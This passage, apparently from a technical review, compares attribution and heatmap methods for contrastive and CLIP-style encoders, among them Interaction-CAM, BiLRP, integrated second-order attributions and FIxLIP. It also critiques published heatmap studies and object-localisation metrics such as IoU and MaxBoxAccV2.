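$$G_{kl}=\sum_i\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{1,i}}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^l_{2,i}},$$

where $i$ runs over the locations of the grid. Each channel keeps only its largest entry, $g_{1,k}=\max_l G_{kl}$ for the first image and $g_{2,l}=\max_k G_{kl}$ for the second. The final maps are

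$$E_1=\sum_k[c_k\,g_{1,k}]_+A_1^k,\qquad E_2=\sum_k[c_k\,g_{2,k}]_+A_2^k.$$

Interaction-CAM still produces two separate heatmaps. In the example above, with averaging as the reduction, it gives 32 to every half of every photograph, so its heatmaps are also the same for all three rows. The method can change which channels count, but its heatmaps can't show which regions matched.

The maximum in the gradient term can also give a positive weight to a channel that lowers the similarity. In a ResNet's last layer, where every location of a channel has the same gradient, $G_{kl}$ is proportional to the product of two channel gradients. Suppose the first channel's gradient is 0.3 in the first image and 0.1 in the second, and the second channel's is −0.2 and −0.4. The first channel's largest product is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the second channel's is −0.2 × −0.4 = 0.08. The second channel therefore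 gets the larger weight, even though strengthening it would lower the similarity. ReLU activations make $c_k$ non-negative as well, so the clipping in the final formula removes nothing. Cosine similarity normally produces gradients of both signs, so bright regions in an Interaction-CAM map of such a network, computed from the formula as printed, may include ones that made the images less similar.

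### Varying the augmentation and covering both images

The two views in contrastive training differ by random transformations, and a single gradient describes the similarity at only one strength of them. Averaged Transforms, also from Sammani and colleagues, covers a range. It takes one transformation, such as colour distortion, at $Z$ strengths $t_1,\dots,t_Z$, computes the gradient of the similarity at each strength and multiplies the average by the image:

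$$M_1=I_1\odot\frac1Z\sum_{n=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial}{\partial I_1}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(I_1,t_n(I_2)\big).$$

The second image gets its map in the same way. The procedure resembles Integrated Gradients, but it multiplies the gradients by the image itself rather than by the difference between a path's endpoints, so the values do not add up to a known total. Stronger transformations tend to dominate the average, because at the weakest strength the two views are almost the same and the gradient of their cosine similarity nearly vanishes.

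Sammani and colleagues describe a shortcut that blends an image into its strongly transformed copy in steps of 10%. This works well for colour removal, since an equal blend of a photograph and its grey copy is the same photograph with half the colour. They also test rotation, where a blend is a double exposure that looks like neither view.

Occlusion methods cover parts of an image and need no gradients. In conditional occlusion, a 64-by-64-pixel mask slides over one image while the other stays unchanged, and the map records how much the similarity falls at each position. The map can miss an important region if the rest of the image is enough to keep the similarity high. For example, if the mask hides a giraffe's head, the neck and the savannah may still match the second image, so the head appears unimportant.

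Pairwise occlusion therefore covers random rectangles in both images at once, usually 100 pairs of them, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. Each weight goes to only one rectangle of the pair, since one may have hidden a dog's face and the other an empty wall. The method selects the rectangle in the image whose features have become shorter, on the assumption that it hid the more active features. This discards the information about pairs that covering both images could have provided. Pairwise occlusion also did worse than the simpler version on nearly all of Sammani and colleagues' own measures, which they attribute to the large blocks of equal value in its heatmaps.

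### Scores for pairs of regions

The four columns in the table above are what a second-order attribution provides: a value for each pair of input features, one from each image. The structure of the dot product makes these values easy to compute. Let $f$ be the encoder, $x$ and $x'$ the two images, and

$$y=f(x)\cdot f(x')=\sum_m f_m(x)\,f_m(x').$$

Differentiate $y$ with respect to pixel $x_i$ of the first image. The second embedding doesn't depend on that pixel, so it stays in place as a constant. Differentiate the result with respect to pixel $x'_j$ of the second image, and now the first factor stays in place:

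$$\frac{\partial^2y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_j}=\sum_m\frac{\partial f_m(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial f_m(x')}{\partial x'_j}.$$

The mixed second derivative needs only first derivatives of each branch. This matters for ReLU networks, whose ordinary second derivatives are zero almost everywhere because the networks are piecewise linear.

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, multiply this derivative by the two pixel values and call the method Hessian×Product. The score for a pair of pixels is then a sum over embedding dimensions, where each term is the product of two ordinary Input×Gradient values. If the encoder is a ReLU network without bias terms, the scores add up exactly to $y$.

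In the first row of the table, the animal dimension has the map (2, 0) on both photographs, so it contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the pair of animal halves and nothing to the other pairs. The savannah dimension contributes the other 4. If the second photograph is mirrored, its animal map becomes (0, 2) and the animal dimension's 4 moves to the other column. The method still matches the two animal halves because it multiplies the maps one dimension at a time before adding them up.

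Input×Gradient becomes noisy in deep networks, and Hessian×Product inherits the noise. BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues' main proposal, replaces the gradient maps with layer-wise relevance propagation:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x')=\sum_m\mathrm{LRP}(f_m,x)\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(f_m,x').$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the table of all products between the entries of two maps. For each embedding dimension, LRP passes relevance down from a unit $k$ to the units $j$ below it according to

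$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{j'k})}\,R_k,\qquad \rho(w)=w+\gamma\max(w,0),$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ the weight between the units. A positive $\gamma$ favours connections that raised the activation above. With $\gamma=0$, BiLRP reduces to Hessian×Product.

Eberle and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, where a correct explanation must connect exactly the matching digits. Hessian×Product found most of the connections but added spurious negative ones, and a small positive $\gamma$ removed many of these. The best setting varies, and for VGG-16, an image classifier, they lowered $\gamma$ in stages from 0.5 in the early layers to 0 in the last. Sammani and colleagues object that a user must choose a rule for each layer and derive new ones for components such as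 batch normalisation and attention.

Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, which is a practical obstacle. Eberle and colleagues used images of 128 by 128 pixels and pooled the result over blocks of 8 by 8, which leaves 65,536 pairs of blocks. BiLRP also needs one LRP pass per image for every embedding dimension, so they used a random projection to reduce VGG-16's features to 100 dimensions. SimCLR would need 256 passes for the 128-dimensional output of its projection head and 4,096 for the 2,048-dimensional output of its encoder.

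*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel et al., 2024) applies BiLRP to SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP, and draws lines between the two images to connect the pairs of features that contribute most to their similarity. In some of the paper's chest X-rays, the lines connect printed text.

### Pair scores for cosine similarity

BiLRP explains a dot product, while contrastive models compare embeddings by cosine similarity. The two ways to adapt BiLRP to cosine similarity give different results. The first, like HiLRP, treats the lengths of both embeddings as constants and divides the dot-product scores by them. For the first row of the table, this gives 0.5 to each matching pair and 0 to the others, which add up to the cosine similarity of 1.

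The second takes the mixed derivative of the true cosine. It still factorises, because a cosine is a dot product of normalised embeddings, each of which depends on only one image. The scores are now 0.25 for the two matching pairs and −0.25 for the two mismatched ones, which sum to zero. The mismatched scores are negative because strengthening the animal in one photograph and the savannah in the other makes the embeddings point in different directions, whereas strengthening the animal in both keeps them aligned.

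Two separate heatmaps of the cosine similarity would be blank for this row, since the embeddings are identical, but the pair scores are not.

### Choosing a reference input

A product with the pixel value measures contribution relative to a black image. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, make the reference explicit by extending Integrated Gradients to two inputs. They average each encoder's derivatives along a straight path from a reference input to the real one. If $r$ and $r'$ are the references, and $J_{mi}$ and $J'_{mj}$ the averaged derivatives, the score for a pair of features is

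$$R_{ij}=(x_i-r_i)\Big(\sum_mJ_{mi}J'_{mj}\Big)(x'_j-r'_j).$$

*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, points out that this method has the same form as BiLRP, a product of two matrices of derivatives or similar quantities. The integrated version computes them along a path of inputs, while BiLRP uses rules for each layer. Moeller and colleagues also show that a second-order form of Grad-CAM is a special case of their method.

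*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), which applies the method to CLIP, describes ordinary Integrated Gradients as inapplicable to models with two encoders. That claim is too strong, because a user can hold one input fixed and explain the other, but the result is again a single heatmap that doesn't show pairs of features across the two inputs.

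Write $y(x,x')$ for the similarity of two inputs. The pair scores add up to

$$y(x,x')-y(r,x')-y(x,r')+y(r,r'),$$

which equals the similarity itself only if the last three terms are zero or cancel. Moeller and colleagues use a black image and a caption of padding tokens, and assume that both are uninformative enough for these terms to be close to zero. Suppose instead that a photograph and its caption have similarity 0.30, the black image and the caption 0.20, the photograph and the padding 0.18, and the two references 0.15. The pair scores then add up to 0.07, less than a quarter of the similarity they are supposed to explain.

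The assumption cannot hold for two photographs if both sides use the same encoder and the same black image, and are compared by cosine similarity. The last term is then the similarity of the black image to itself, which is 1. If the photographs have similarity 0.7 and each has similarity 0.2 to the black image, the scores add up to 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.3.

The sum above can also be written as $(f(x)-f(r))\cdot(f'(x')-f'(r'))$, where $f'$ is the second encoder. This is the dot product of the embeddings after the reference has moved to the origin. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, build this shift into the model. They subtract the reference's embedding from every sentence embedding, so that the reference scores exactly zero with everything. Cosine similarity is undefined for the zero vector, which has no direction, so they have to switch to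 the dot product. Both changes alter the similarities, so they fine-tune the model again, and the best model's correlation with human judgements falls by 1.7 points. The scores then add up correctly, but they explain the adjusted model, not the original.

The averages along the path introduce a separate error, which depends on the model and the layer. In one of Möller and colleagues' sentence models, 50 steps brought the sum of the scores within about 0.005 of the prediction for a late layer, but 2,500 steps were not enough for early layers. A user can measure this error by comparing this sum with the four-term expression.

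Some inputs have no obvious neutral value. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) study models that match photographs or satellite images with coordinates. Their heatmap method, CLIP Surgery, normally uses an empty caption to estimate noise, but coordinates have no empty equivalent because every pair is a real place. They use the north pole instead, because the training data for most such models contain few or no images from there. An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily neutral, though. The pole's embedding could lie close to those of snowy landscapes, for example, and the choice would then affect maps of snow more than maps of cities. Measuring a candidate input's similarity to a varied sample of images before drawing heatmaps would reveal such a bias.

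### Interactions between images and captions

Work on CLIP and similar models has since turned to methods that do not assume a neutral reference. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, propose FIxLIP, which treats image patches and words as players in a cooperative game. The value of a group of players is the similarity when only those patches and words remain visible and a baseline replaces the rest. FIxLIP approximates this value for every possible group $M$ by

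$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij},$$

and finds the numbers $e$ by least squares on randomly masked inputs. With only one patch and one word, the fit is exact and the pair term $e_{ij}$ is the same four-term expression as above. In the earlier numerical example, the constant is 0.15, the photograph alone adds 0.03, the caption alone adds 0.05 and the pair adds 0.07. These add up to the full 0.30, because FIxLIP keeps the terms that the integrated method assumes to be zero. It also includes pairs within the image and within the caption.

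Heavily masked images look unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to them may not show how it responds to normal inputs. FIxLIP controls the amount of masking with $p$, the probability that each patch or word stays visible. At $p = 0.7$ most samples resemble the original, while at $p = 0.3$ most of the image is missing. Different values of $p$ can give different explanations of the same similarity, so the caption of any such figure should give $p$.

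A CLIP model with 196 image patches and a 30-token caption has 25,425 pairs, which require many samples. Because the encoders work independently, FIxLIP can encode 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions, then compare every image with every caption to get a million similarities from 2,000 encodings. The same approach should work for two photographs. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the game to a medical image–text model.

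FIxLIP can also produce an ordinary heatmap by giving each patch the score $e_i+p\sum_je_{ij}$, but this again merges the pair scores into one score per patch. In Baniecki and colleagues' tests on grids of several objects, single heatmaps mostly failed to match each word to its object, while pairwise methods succeeded.

FIxLIP does not use gradients. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, combine its approach with gradient-based ones in METAGAME, which explains an existing heatmap instead of the model's output. For an image and a caption, the words are the players in a game, and a group's value is the brightness of one heatmap patch when all other words are masked. Each word's share is its Shapley value, the average change in brightness when that word is added, taken over all orders in which the words could be added.

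Suppose a patch has brightness 0.1 with every word masked, 0.2 with only "black" visible, 0.5 with only "dog" visible and 0.8 with both. Revealing "black" first raises the brightness by 0.1, and revealing it second raises it by 0.3, so its share is the average, 0.2. The share of "dog", calculated the same way, is 0.5. These shares and the initial 0.1 add up to the full 0.8. The shares and the initial brightness always add up to the full brightness, so METAGAME splits a gradient heatmap into one map per word without changing its total.

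The scores are directional, so a word's effect on a patch's brightness may differ from the patch's effect on the word's brightness. The experiments with image–text models cover only the effect of words on patches. METAGAME still relies on masking, although its results for CLIP changed little with the choice of mask. It also inherits any errors in the heatmap it divides up, so if the gradient map gives a patch the wrong value, the shares add up to that wrong value.

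### The similarity of an image to itself

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, explain the dot product of an embedding with itself, but hold one copy fixed:

$$g_x(\tilde x)=f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x).$$

An attribution method then explains $g_x$ at $\tilde x=x$. In effect, this sums the heatmaps of all the embedding's dimensions, weighting each by that dimension's value, so inactive dimensions contribute nothing. Rotating the embedding space does not change the result, although it can change the heatmap of a single coordinate.

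For the plain gradient, the target has a simple interpretation. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $x$. Then

$$\nabla g_x(x)=J^\top f(x)=\tfrac12\nabla\lVert f(x)\rVert^2.$$

The factor of one half appears because only one of the two copies varies. The map shows which pixels could be changed to make the embedding longer. The giraffe photograph's embedding has a squared length of 8, and Input×Gradient on the activations gives 4 to each half of the image. If the animal's activation doubles from 4 to 8, the embedding becomes (4, 2) and the animal gets 16 out of 20, so strong activations dominate these maps.

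Cosine similarity ignores embedding length, so for a model trained with it, a heatmap of that length shows nothing about what makes two images similar. If short embeddings indicate unfamiliar images, as Draganov and colleagues found for SimCLR, the map may show what made an image familiar. It may also be informative about a probe on the encoder's output, which may use length unless its user normalises the features first. Either use needs separate evidence that length matters in that case.

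With Integrated Gradients, the values add up to $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2-f(x)\cdot f(\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is a baseline image. Both the direction and the length of the embedding change along the path between the two images, so the map mixes the two effects. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested several versions on SimCLR and other models, and found that masking the highest-ranked pixels moved the embedding further than masking random ones. However, they measured the movement as a straight-line distance, which also grows when an embedding only becomes shorter. Testing whether the pixels matter for cosine similarity would require measuring the angle between the embeddings before and after masking.

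## What researchers have seen in the maps

The simplest way to use a heatmap is to look at it and judge whether the bright regions make sense. Several research groups have studied self-supervised models this way, and most report that the models depend on backgrounds or textures more than a person would expect. These observations are useful as hypotheses but are weak evidence of what a model relies on, because the researchers chose the images, judged the maps by eye and did not all explain the same target score.

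### Highlighted backgrounds

In *Distilling Localization for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) examined three contrastive models: MoCo; InstDisc, which treats every photograph as its own class; and CMC, which uses an image's lightness and its colours as the two views. They trained a linear classifier on each model's features and traced the gradient of its class score back to the pixels. They also looked up each image's three nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar embeddings.

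Zhao and colleagues concentrated on images that the models got wrong. In a "considerable number" of these, the image resembled its neighbours mainly in the background, and the gradients were spread across the background too. A supervised network's gradients centred on the objects instead, and its neighbours resembled the image mainly in those objects. Zhao and colleagues concluded that contrastive models use the whole scene and that backgrounds easily interfere with their predictions. They do not report how many images they inspected or what share fitted the pattern.

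The neighbours give this conclusion some support, because finding them requires neither gradients nor labels. The comparison with the supervised network is less convincing. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, MoCo classified 60.6% of ImageNet images correctly and a supervised network 77.7%, so the supervised network probably got many of the chosen images right. A collection of the supervised network's mistakes might also have shown distracting backgrounds.

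Shu and colleagues reported a similar pattern for MoCo v2 and for VICReg, a method that avoids collapse without negatives by keeping the embedding's coordinates varied and uncorrelated. They drew Grad-CAM maps for photographs of birds, cars and aircraft, and judged that background patterns tend to distract both models. They showed examples but did not count how many maps had this problem.

In a footnote, Shu and colleagues cite poor image retrieval as numerical support. MoCo v2's nearest neighbour for a bird photograph showed the right species only 17.07% of the time. A supervised ImageNet network did worse on the same test, at 10.65%, so the low figure is not evidence of a weakness specific to self-supervised training. The paper's preprint gives a very different figure for MoCo v2, 42.72%, and omits the footnote.

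The bird maps also seem to conflict with those of Mo and colleagues, whose ContraCAM maps usually marked the birds in the same collection. The target score may explain the difference. Shu and colleagues' printed formula uses the gradient of the whole contrastive loss, but the pseudocode in their preprint uses only the similarity of the positive pair. The pseudocode therefore gives the maps the intended sign, which the printed formula left in doubt, and leaves the negatives out of the calculation.

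If Shu and colleagues' published heatmaps come from the same code, they show what two views of a photograph have in common. ContraCAM's first pass shows what distinguishes a photograph from others. The leaves around a bird appear in both views and in many other bird photographs, so they could be bright in Shu and colleagues' maps and dim in ContraCAM's, even for the same network. The networks may also have differed, since Shu and colleagues started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

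### Why a bright background need not be a mistake

Contrastive training rewards a model for recognising that two crops come from the same photograph, but it never indicates which part of the photograph is the object. Zhao and colleagues point out that the random crops and colour changes treat foreground and background pixels alike.

Suppose a cow fills a quarter of a photograph of a meadow. A small crop can miss it, so one view may show the cow with some grass and the other only grass. The model has to place these views close together and far from views of other photographs. Because the cow appears in only one view, the model has to match them using the grass, the light or some other feature of the scene, and a model that ignored backgrounds would fail on this pair.

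Some researchers change the crops for this reason. *Exploring Localization for Self-supervised Fine-grained Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes SaliencySwap, a procedure that varies the background but keeps at least part of the foreground object in every view, so that the encoder doesn't learn features from views that show only background.

A bright background in a map of the contrastive score or of a similarity may show that the model is doing what its training rewarded. Relying on the background becomes a problem when someone reuses the encoder for a task in which the background is misleading, such as telling apart bird species that live in the same woods. Shu and colleagues make the same distinction. They expect a model to learn any pattern that lowers the training loss, and object only that many of these patterns don't help to distinguish species.

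The background can be useful even in later tasks. When Zhao and colleagues masked MoCo's final features to keep only those from the estimated foreground, classification performance fell by 19%. They suggest that the model had lost too much context. They also retrained MoCo with objects cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 62.8% when they did this to 30% of the images, but fell to 47.6% when they did it to all of them. The last result is hard to interpret because that model never trained on an object in its original surroundings, but the results don't support the idea that a model should ignore backgrounds altogether.

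### Eyes, roads and stripes

Sammani and colleagues studied pairs of images, mainly with SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR. Their target was the cosine similarity of the two images, and most of their examples use Interaction-CAM.

Some of the maps look sensible. For two views of a wolf, both heatmaps highlight the area around the eye, and for two views of a flamingo, both highlight the wing. For two views of a dog, and for two of a cat, the heatmaps highlight different parts of the face. Sammani and colleagues count all of these as meaningful concepts. This standard is lenient because it accepts heatmaps that mark the same part of the animal and heatmaps that mark different parts. The viewer also has to match the eye in one view to the eye in the other.

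Another pair shows a tricycle on a road. The heatmaps highlight the road more than the tricycle, although both appear in both views, and Sammani and colleagues present this as a model focusing on a meaningless concept. However, a road that appears in both views is a good reason to call them similar. Interaction-CAM can also highlight regions that lower the similarity, so we may learn little about the model from the bright road.

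When ordinary Grad-CAM or simple occlusion highlights irrelevant regions, Sammani and colleagues blame the attribution method and propose a better one, but when Interaction-CAM highlights a road, they blame the model. Either explanation could be right in each case, and a heatmap alone can't show whether the model relied on the irrelevant region or the method misrepresented what the model relied on.

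Sammani and colleagues' best-known examples concern texture. In two pairs of images, each showing a tiger and a tiger cat (a striped domestic cat), the heatmaps highlighted the striped fur. SimCLRv2 gave the pairs similarities of 0.70 and 0.71. The researchers then collected 50 pairs of images of different objects with a common texture and judged that texture explained the similarity in 32 of them (64%).

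This percentage does not measure how often SimCLRv2 relies on texture, because every pair was chosen for a shared texture. Estimating that would require pairs chosen without regard to texture, and a useful comparison would include pairs that share a shape or colour instead. A more basic problem is that a heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not which property of that region matters. A bright patch on a tiger's flank could mean that the model responds to stripes, to orange fur or to the outline of a large cat.

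Sammani and colleagues also looked at pairs that had the same content but low similarity, and noticed that many included a blurred and darkened image. They applied both changes to 50 pairs and judged that 47 of the 50 explanations (94%) highlighted meaningless concepts, mostly regions away from the main subject. They concluded that this combination harms the model and that designers should be careful with brightness changes during training.

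The result suggests that blur and darkness disrupt either the model or the heatmaps, but the conclusion about training goes further than the evidence. The researchers do not report how many maps they would have judged meaningless for the same pairs without these changes, and they did not train a model without darkening to see whether it improved. Zhao and colleagues' tests give some reason to doubt the conclusion, because adding colour jitter, which normally includes random changes in brightness, raised the accuracy of a MoCo model from 40.4% to 56.9%. That test changed several colour properties at once, so it doesn't show whether strong darkening helps or harms.

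"Meaningless" is also a human judgement. Sammani and colleagues argue in the same paper that similarity heatmaps should not be scored by their overlap with objects, because a model can compare images without locating the whole object. By that argument, a heatmap that misses the main subject isn't necessarily wrong. They acknowledge that these analyses are only qualitative and that more examples might reveal other patterns.

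### A cat on a laptop

In *Rectified LpJEPA*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) combined heatmaps with a change to the image. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with a method that uses no negatives. The method pulls the features of two views together and pushes the features as a whole towards a distribution in which many values are exactly zero. In the sparsest version discussed here, about 1% of the values are nonzero.

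Kuang and colleagues gave several models a photograph of a tabby cat lying on a laptop and retrieved the images whose projection-head outputs were most similar to the photograph's. SimCLR returned a mixture of cats and laptops. Most of the sparse models returned mainly cats, but the sparsest returned almost only laptops. A Grad-CAM-style heatmap for that model also placed much of its weight on the background.

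The sparsest model might have lost the information about the cat, or the laptop might have outweighed it. To find out, Kuang and colleagues cropped the photograph so that only the cat remained. The same model now returned cats, and its heatmap highlighted the cat, so they concluded that it had kept the information. To explain the original result, they hypothesize that features of the cat and the laptop compete when both are in view.

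The change in retrieval is good evidence that the model can still represent the cat. The change in the heatmap adds little, because the crop left no laptop to highlight. The crop also made the cat larger in the frame, so this test does not prove that competition from the laptop caused the original result. A better test would cover the laptop and keep the cat at its original size.

The heatmap was computed from the squared length of the projection head's output, while the search used cosine similarity, which ignores length. The heatmap therefore doesn't explain the retrieval, even though the two results agree for this photograph. Kuang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the examples they examined.

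### How selection affects the evidence

It is tempting to count these studies as repeated observations of one weakness, but they do not measure the same quantity:

| Study | Models | Target score | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | InstDisc, CMC, MoCo | Class score of a linear classifier on the features | Misclassified images, no count |
| Shu and colleagues | MoCo v2, VICReg | Contrastive loss in the printed formula, positive similarity in the pseudocode | Examples of birds, cars and aircraft, no count |
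| Sammani and colleagues | Mainly SimCLRv2 | Cosine similarity of two images | Single examples and two sets of 50 pairs |
| Kuang and colleagues | Rectified LpJEPA, SimCLR and others | Squared length of the projection head's output | One photograph and a crop of it |

A bright background means something different in each row. In Zhao and colleagues' maps, it means small changes to the background would alter a class score, which also depends on the labels used to train the classifier. In a similarity map, it may mean two images share a setting. In a map of squared length, it means the background contributes to a strong output, whether or not other images share the feature.

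Selecting examples can also make a rare pattern look typical. Suppose a model's heatmaps highlight the background in 10% of images. A researcher who looks through 200 heatmaps will find about 20 that do this, enough to fill a figure. Another researcher could fill a figure with heatmaps from the same 200 that highlight objects. Both could be acting honestly, since people naturally pick the clearest examples of what they think they have found.

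Choosing a method gives researchers a second opportunity for selection. Grad-CAM needs a grid of activations, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, has several candidates in every layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard classifier with 12 layers. Six locations per layer and two ways of weighting the activations give 144 possible heatmaps for a single image and class. When Wall and colleagues drew such maps for a photograph of a terrier, some highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like the reverse of the dog.

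They also reviewed 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or related methods to vision transformers. Of these, 101 (58%) cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Those methods leave these choices open, so readers may be unable to tell which heatmap they are looking at or whether the researchers tried others first.

The studies in the table mostly use ResNets, where the last convolutional layer is the usual choice, so the choice of layer is less open. With a contrastive model, researchers must also choose a target, and sometimes a second image or a set of negatives. These choices can change the map substantially. In Mo and colleagues' giraffe example, changing only the negatives moved the highlight from the animal to the background.

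Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing the method and drawing a random sample of images before they look at any heatmaps, then reporting how many fit the pattern. People who don't know which model produced each heatmap could judge the fit. This would give a fair estimate of how often the maps show the pattern. To learn whether the model relies on what the maps highlight, researchers need a prediction that could fail. For example, if the stripes are responsible for the similarity between the tiger and the tiger cat, removing them while keeping the shape and colour should lower that similarity sharply.

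## Overlap with annotated objects

Several image collections come with boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the objects. Comparing heatmaps with these annotations replaces a judgement by eye with a number. The comparison covers every image in the collection, so the result does not depend on which examples a researcher chose to show. The number measures how well a heatmap matches the object's location, but not whether the model relied on the object.

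### Two measures of overlap

Intersection over union (IoU) compares a map with an outline. The user picks a brightness threshold and keeps only the pixels above it, which turns the heatmap into a mask $B$. If $S$ is the annotated object, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|B\cap S|}{|B\cup S|},$$

the area they share divided by the area that either of them covers. Suppose a giraffe fills 20% of a photograph and the mask covers 30%, half of it on the giraffe. The shared area is 15% of the image and the combined area is 35%, so the IoU is 0.43. The mean over all images is the mIoU.

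Object size affects what counts as a good score, because a mask covering the whole image has an IoU equal to the object's share of the image. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) used pet photographs in which the animal fills 29.7% of the image on average, and chest X-rays in which the marked region fills 1.4%. A whole-image mask would score about 0.30 on the pet photographs and 0.01 on the X-rays.

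Many collections have boxes but no outlines. For these, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) recommends a measure called MaxBoxAccV2. It works as follows:

1. Rescale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, and keep the pixels above a brightness threshold $\tau$.
2. Draw the tightest box around each connected patch of those pixels.
3. Compare every box with the annotated one and keep the highest IoU.
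4. Count the share of images in which that IoU reaches a cutoff $\delta$, using whichever $\tau$ makes the share largest for the whole collection.
5. Repeat step 4 for cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and average the three shares.

If the best box around the giraffe has an IoU of 0.6, the photograph counts as a success at the first two cutoffs and a failure at the third. An older measure, MaxBoxAcc from *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), used only the 0.5 cutoff and the largest patch. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) objects that a box barely above the cutoff counts as much as a perfect one, and suggests also reporting the plain IoU. Three cutoffs reduce this problem but don't remove it.

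Step 4 uses annotated boxes to choose $\tau$, so even a map from a network trained without labels benefits from some annotation. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* reports a baseline score of 48.9 on ImageNet for a bright spot drawn in the centre of every image, without any network. This baseline scores well because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. A method that scores 50 is only slightly better.

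### How much the processing contributes to ContraCAM

Mo and colleagues trained MoCo v2 with a small ResNet on each of four datasets: CUB (birds), Flowers, COCO (everyday scenes, often with several objects) and ImageNet-9 (nine broad classes taken from ImageNet). They then measured the mIoU of ContraCAM's masks. The full procedure uses ten passes and sets negative channel weights to zero.

| Version of ContraCAM | CUB | Flowers | COCO | ImageNet-9 |
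|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.249 | 0.374 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| Two passes | 0.402 | 0.662 | 0.182 | 0.220 |
| Five passes | 0.461 | 0.753 | 0.308 | 0.417 |
| Ten passes (full procedure) | 0.460 | 0.776 | 0.319 | 0.427 |
| Twenty passes | 0.458 | 0.737 | 0.318 | 0.419 |
| Negative channel weights kept | 0.287 | 0.555 | 0.242 | 0.361 |

Repetition contributes more to the score than clipping does on all four collections. On ImageNet-9, the score after ten passes is almost five times the score after one. This matters because every pass after the first explains the network's response to a faded copy of the photograph, not to the photograph itself.

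A low IoU after one pass does not show that the network ignored the object. If the giraffe fills 40% of the photograph and the first pass marks only its head, 4% of the image, the IoU is 0.10. A mask as large as the giraffe but mostly on the savannah also scores 0.10 if about 7% of the image lies in both. Precision, the share of the mask that lies on the object, distinguishes the two masks because it is 100% for the head and 18% for the misplaced mask. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* recommends precision and recall over IoU for outlines, mainly because they let users choose their own threshold. Since a single pass often marks only part of an object, many of the low scores probably come from masks that lie on the object but cover little of it, as with the giraffe's head.

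Like the finer 14×14 grid, a conditional random field improves the masks. This standard clean-up method adjusts their edges to follow changes of colour in the photograph. If the heatmap marks a blurry patch on a yellow flower, the method can extend the mask to the edge of the petals. The extra accuracy comes from the photograph's colours, not from the network, and the method probably helps most with objects that stand out from their surroundings, as flowers often do.

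The number of negatives had less effect than any of this. Batches of 4, 16 and 64 random images scored 0.315, 0.317 and 0.319 on COCO, and 0.428, 0.429 and 0.427 on ImageNet-9. Flowers had the largest drop in score from 64 images to 4, and 16 images did no better there than 4. These results apply to random batches, not to one-sided ones like the giraffe-only batch.

Clipping, repeated passes, finer grids and colour-based edges all make ContraCAM better at finding objects, but they do not make the map more faithful to the contrastive score. Clipping even removes negative contributions to the score. Choosing such steps because they increase overlap with annotated objects favours maps that match what a person expects to see, whether or not those maps are faithful to the score.

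### Pixel maps of the same score

Mo and colleagues also compared ContraCAM with pixel maps of the same contrastive score. They used a publicly available MoCo v2 network with a ResNet-50 encoder, trained on ImageNet. ContraCAM had the highest MaxBoxAccV2 on all five collections, but its lead varied widely. On CUB, it scored 64.07, compared with 51.50 for SmoothGrad and 35.44 for Integrated Gradients. On OpenImages, a varied collection of everyday photographs, it scored 49.89, compared with 48.67 for SmoothGrad and 49.48 for Integrated Gradients.

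On ImageNet, ContraCAM scored 55.88, SmoothGrad 51.70 and Integrated Gradients 48.40. A bright spot in the centre, placed without using the image, scored 48.9. By this measure, Integrated Gradients of the contrastive score locates ImageNet objects no better than that baseline.

Part of ContraCAM's lead comes from the shape of its maps. MaxBoxAccV2 draws boxes around connected patches, so smooth maps tend to score higher than scattered dots, even if every dot lies on the object. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* blurs pixel maps before scoring them for this reason, and finds that heavy blurring raises the scores of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In tests on supervised classifiers, class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, still located objects better than any of the pixel methods did with blurring.

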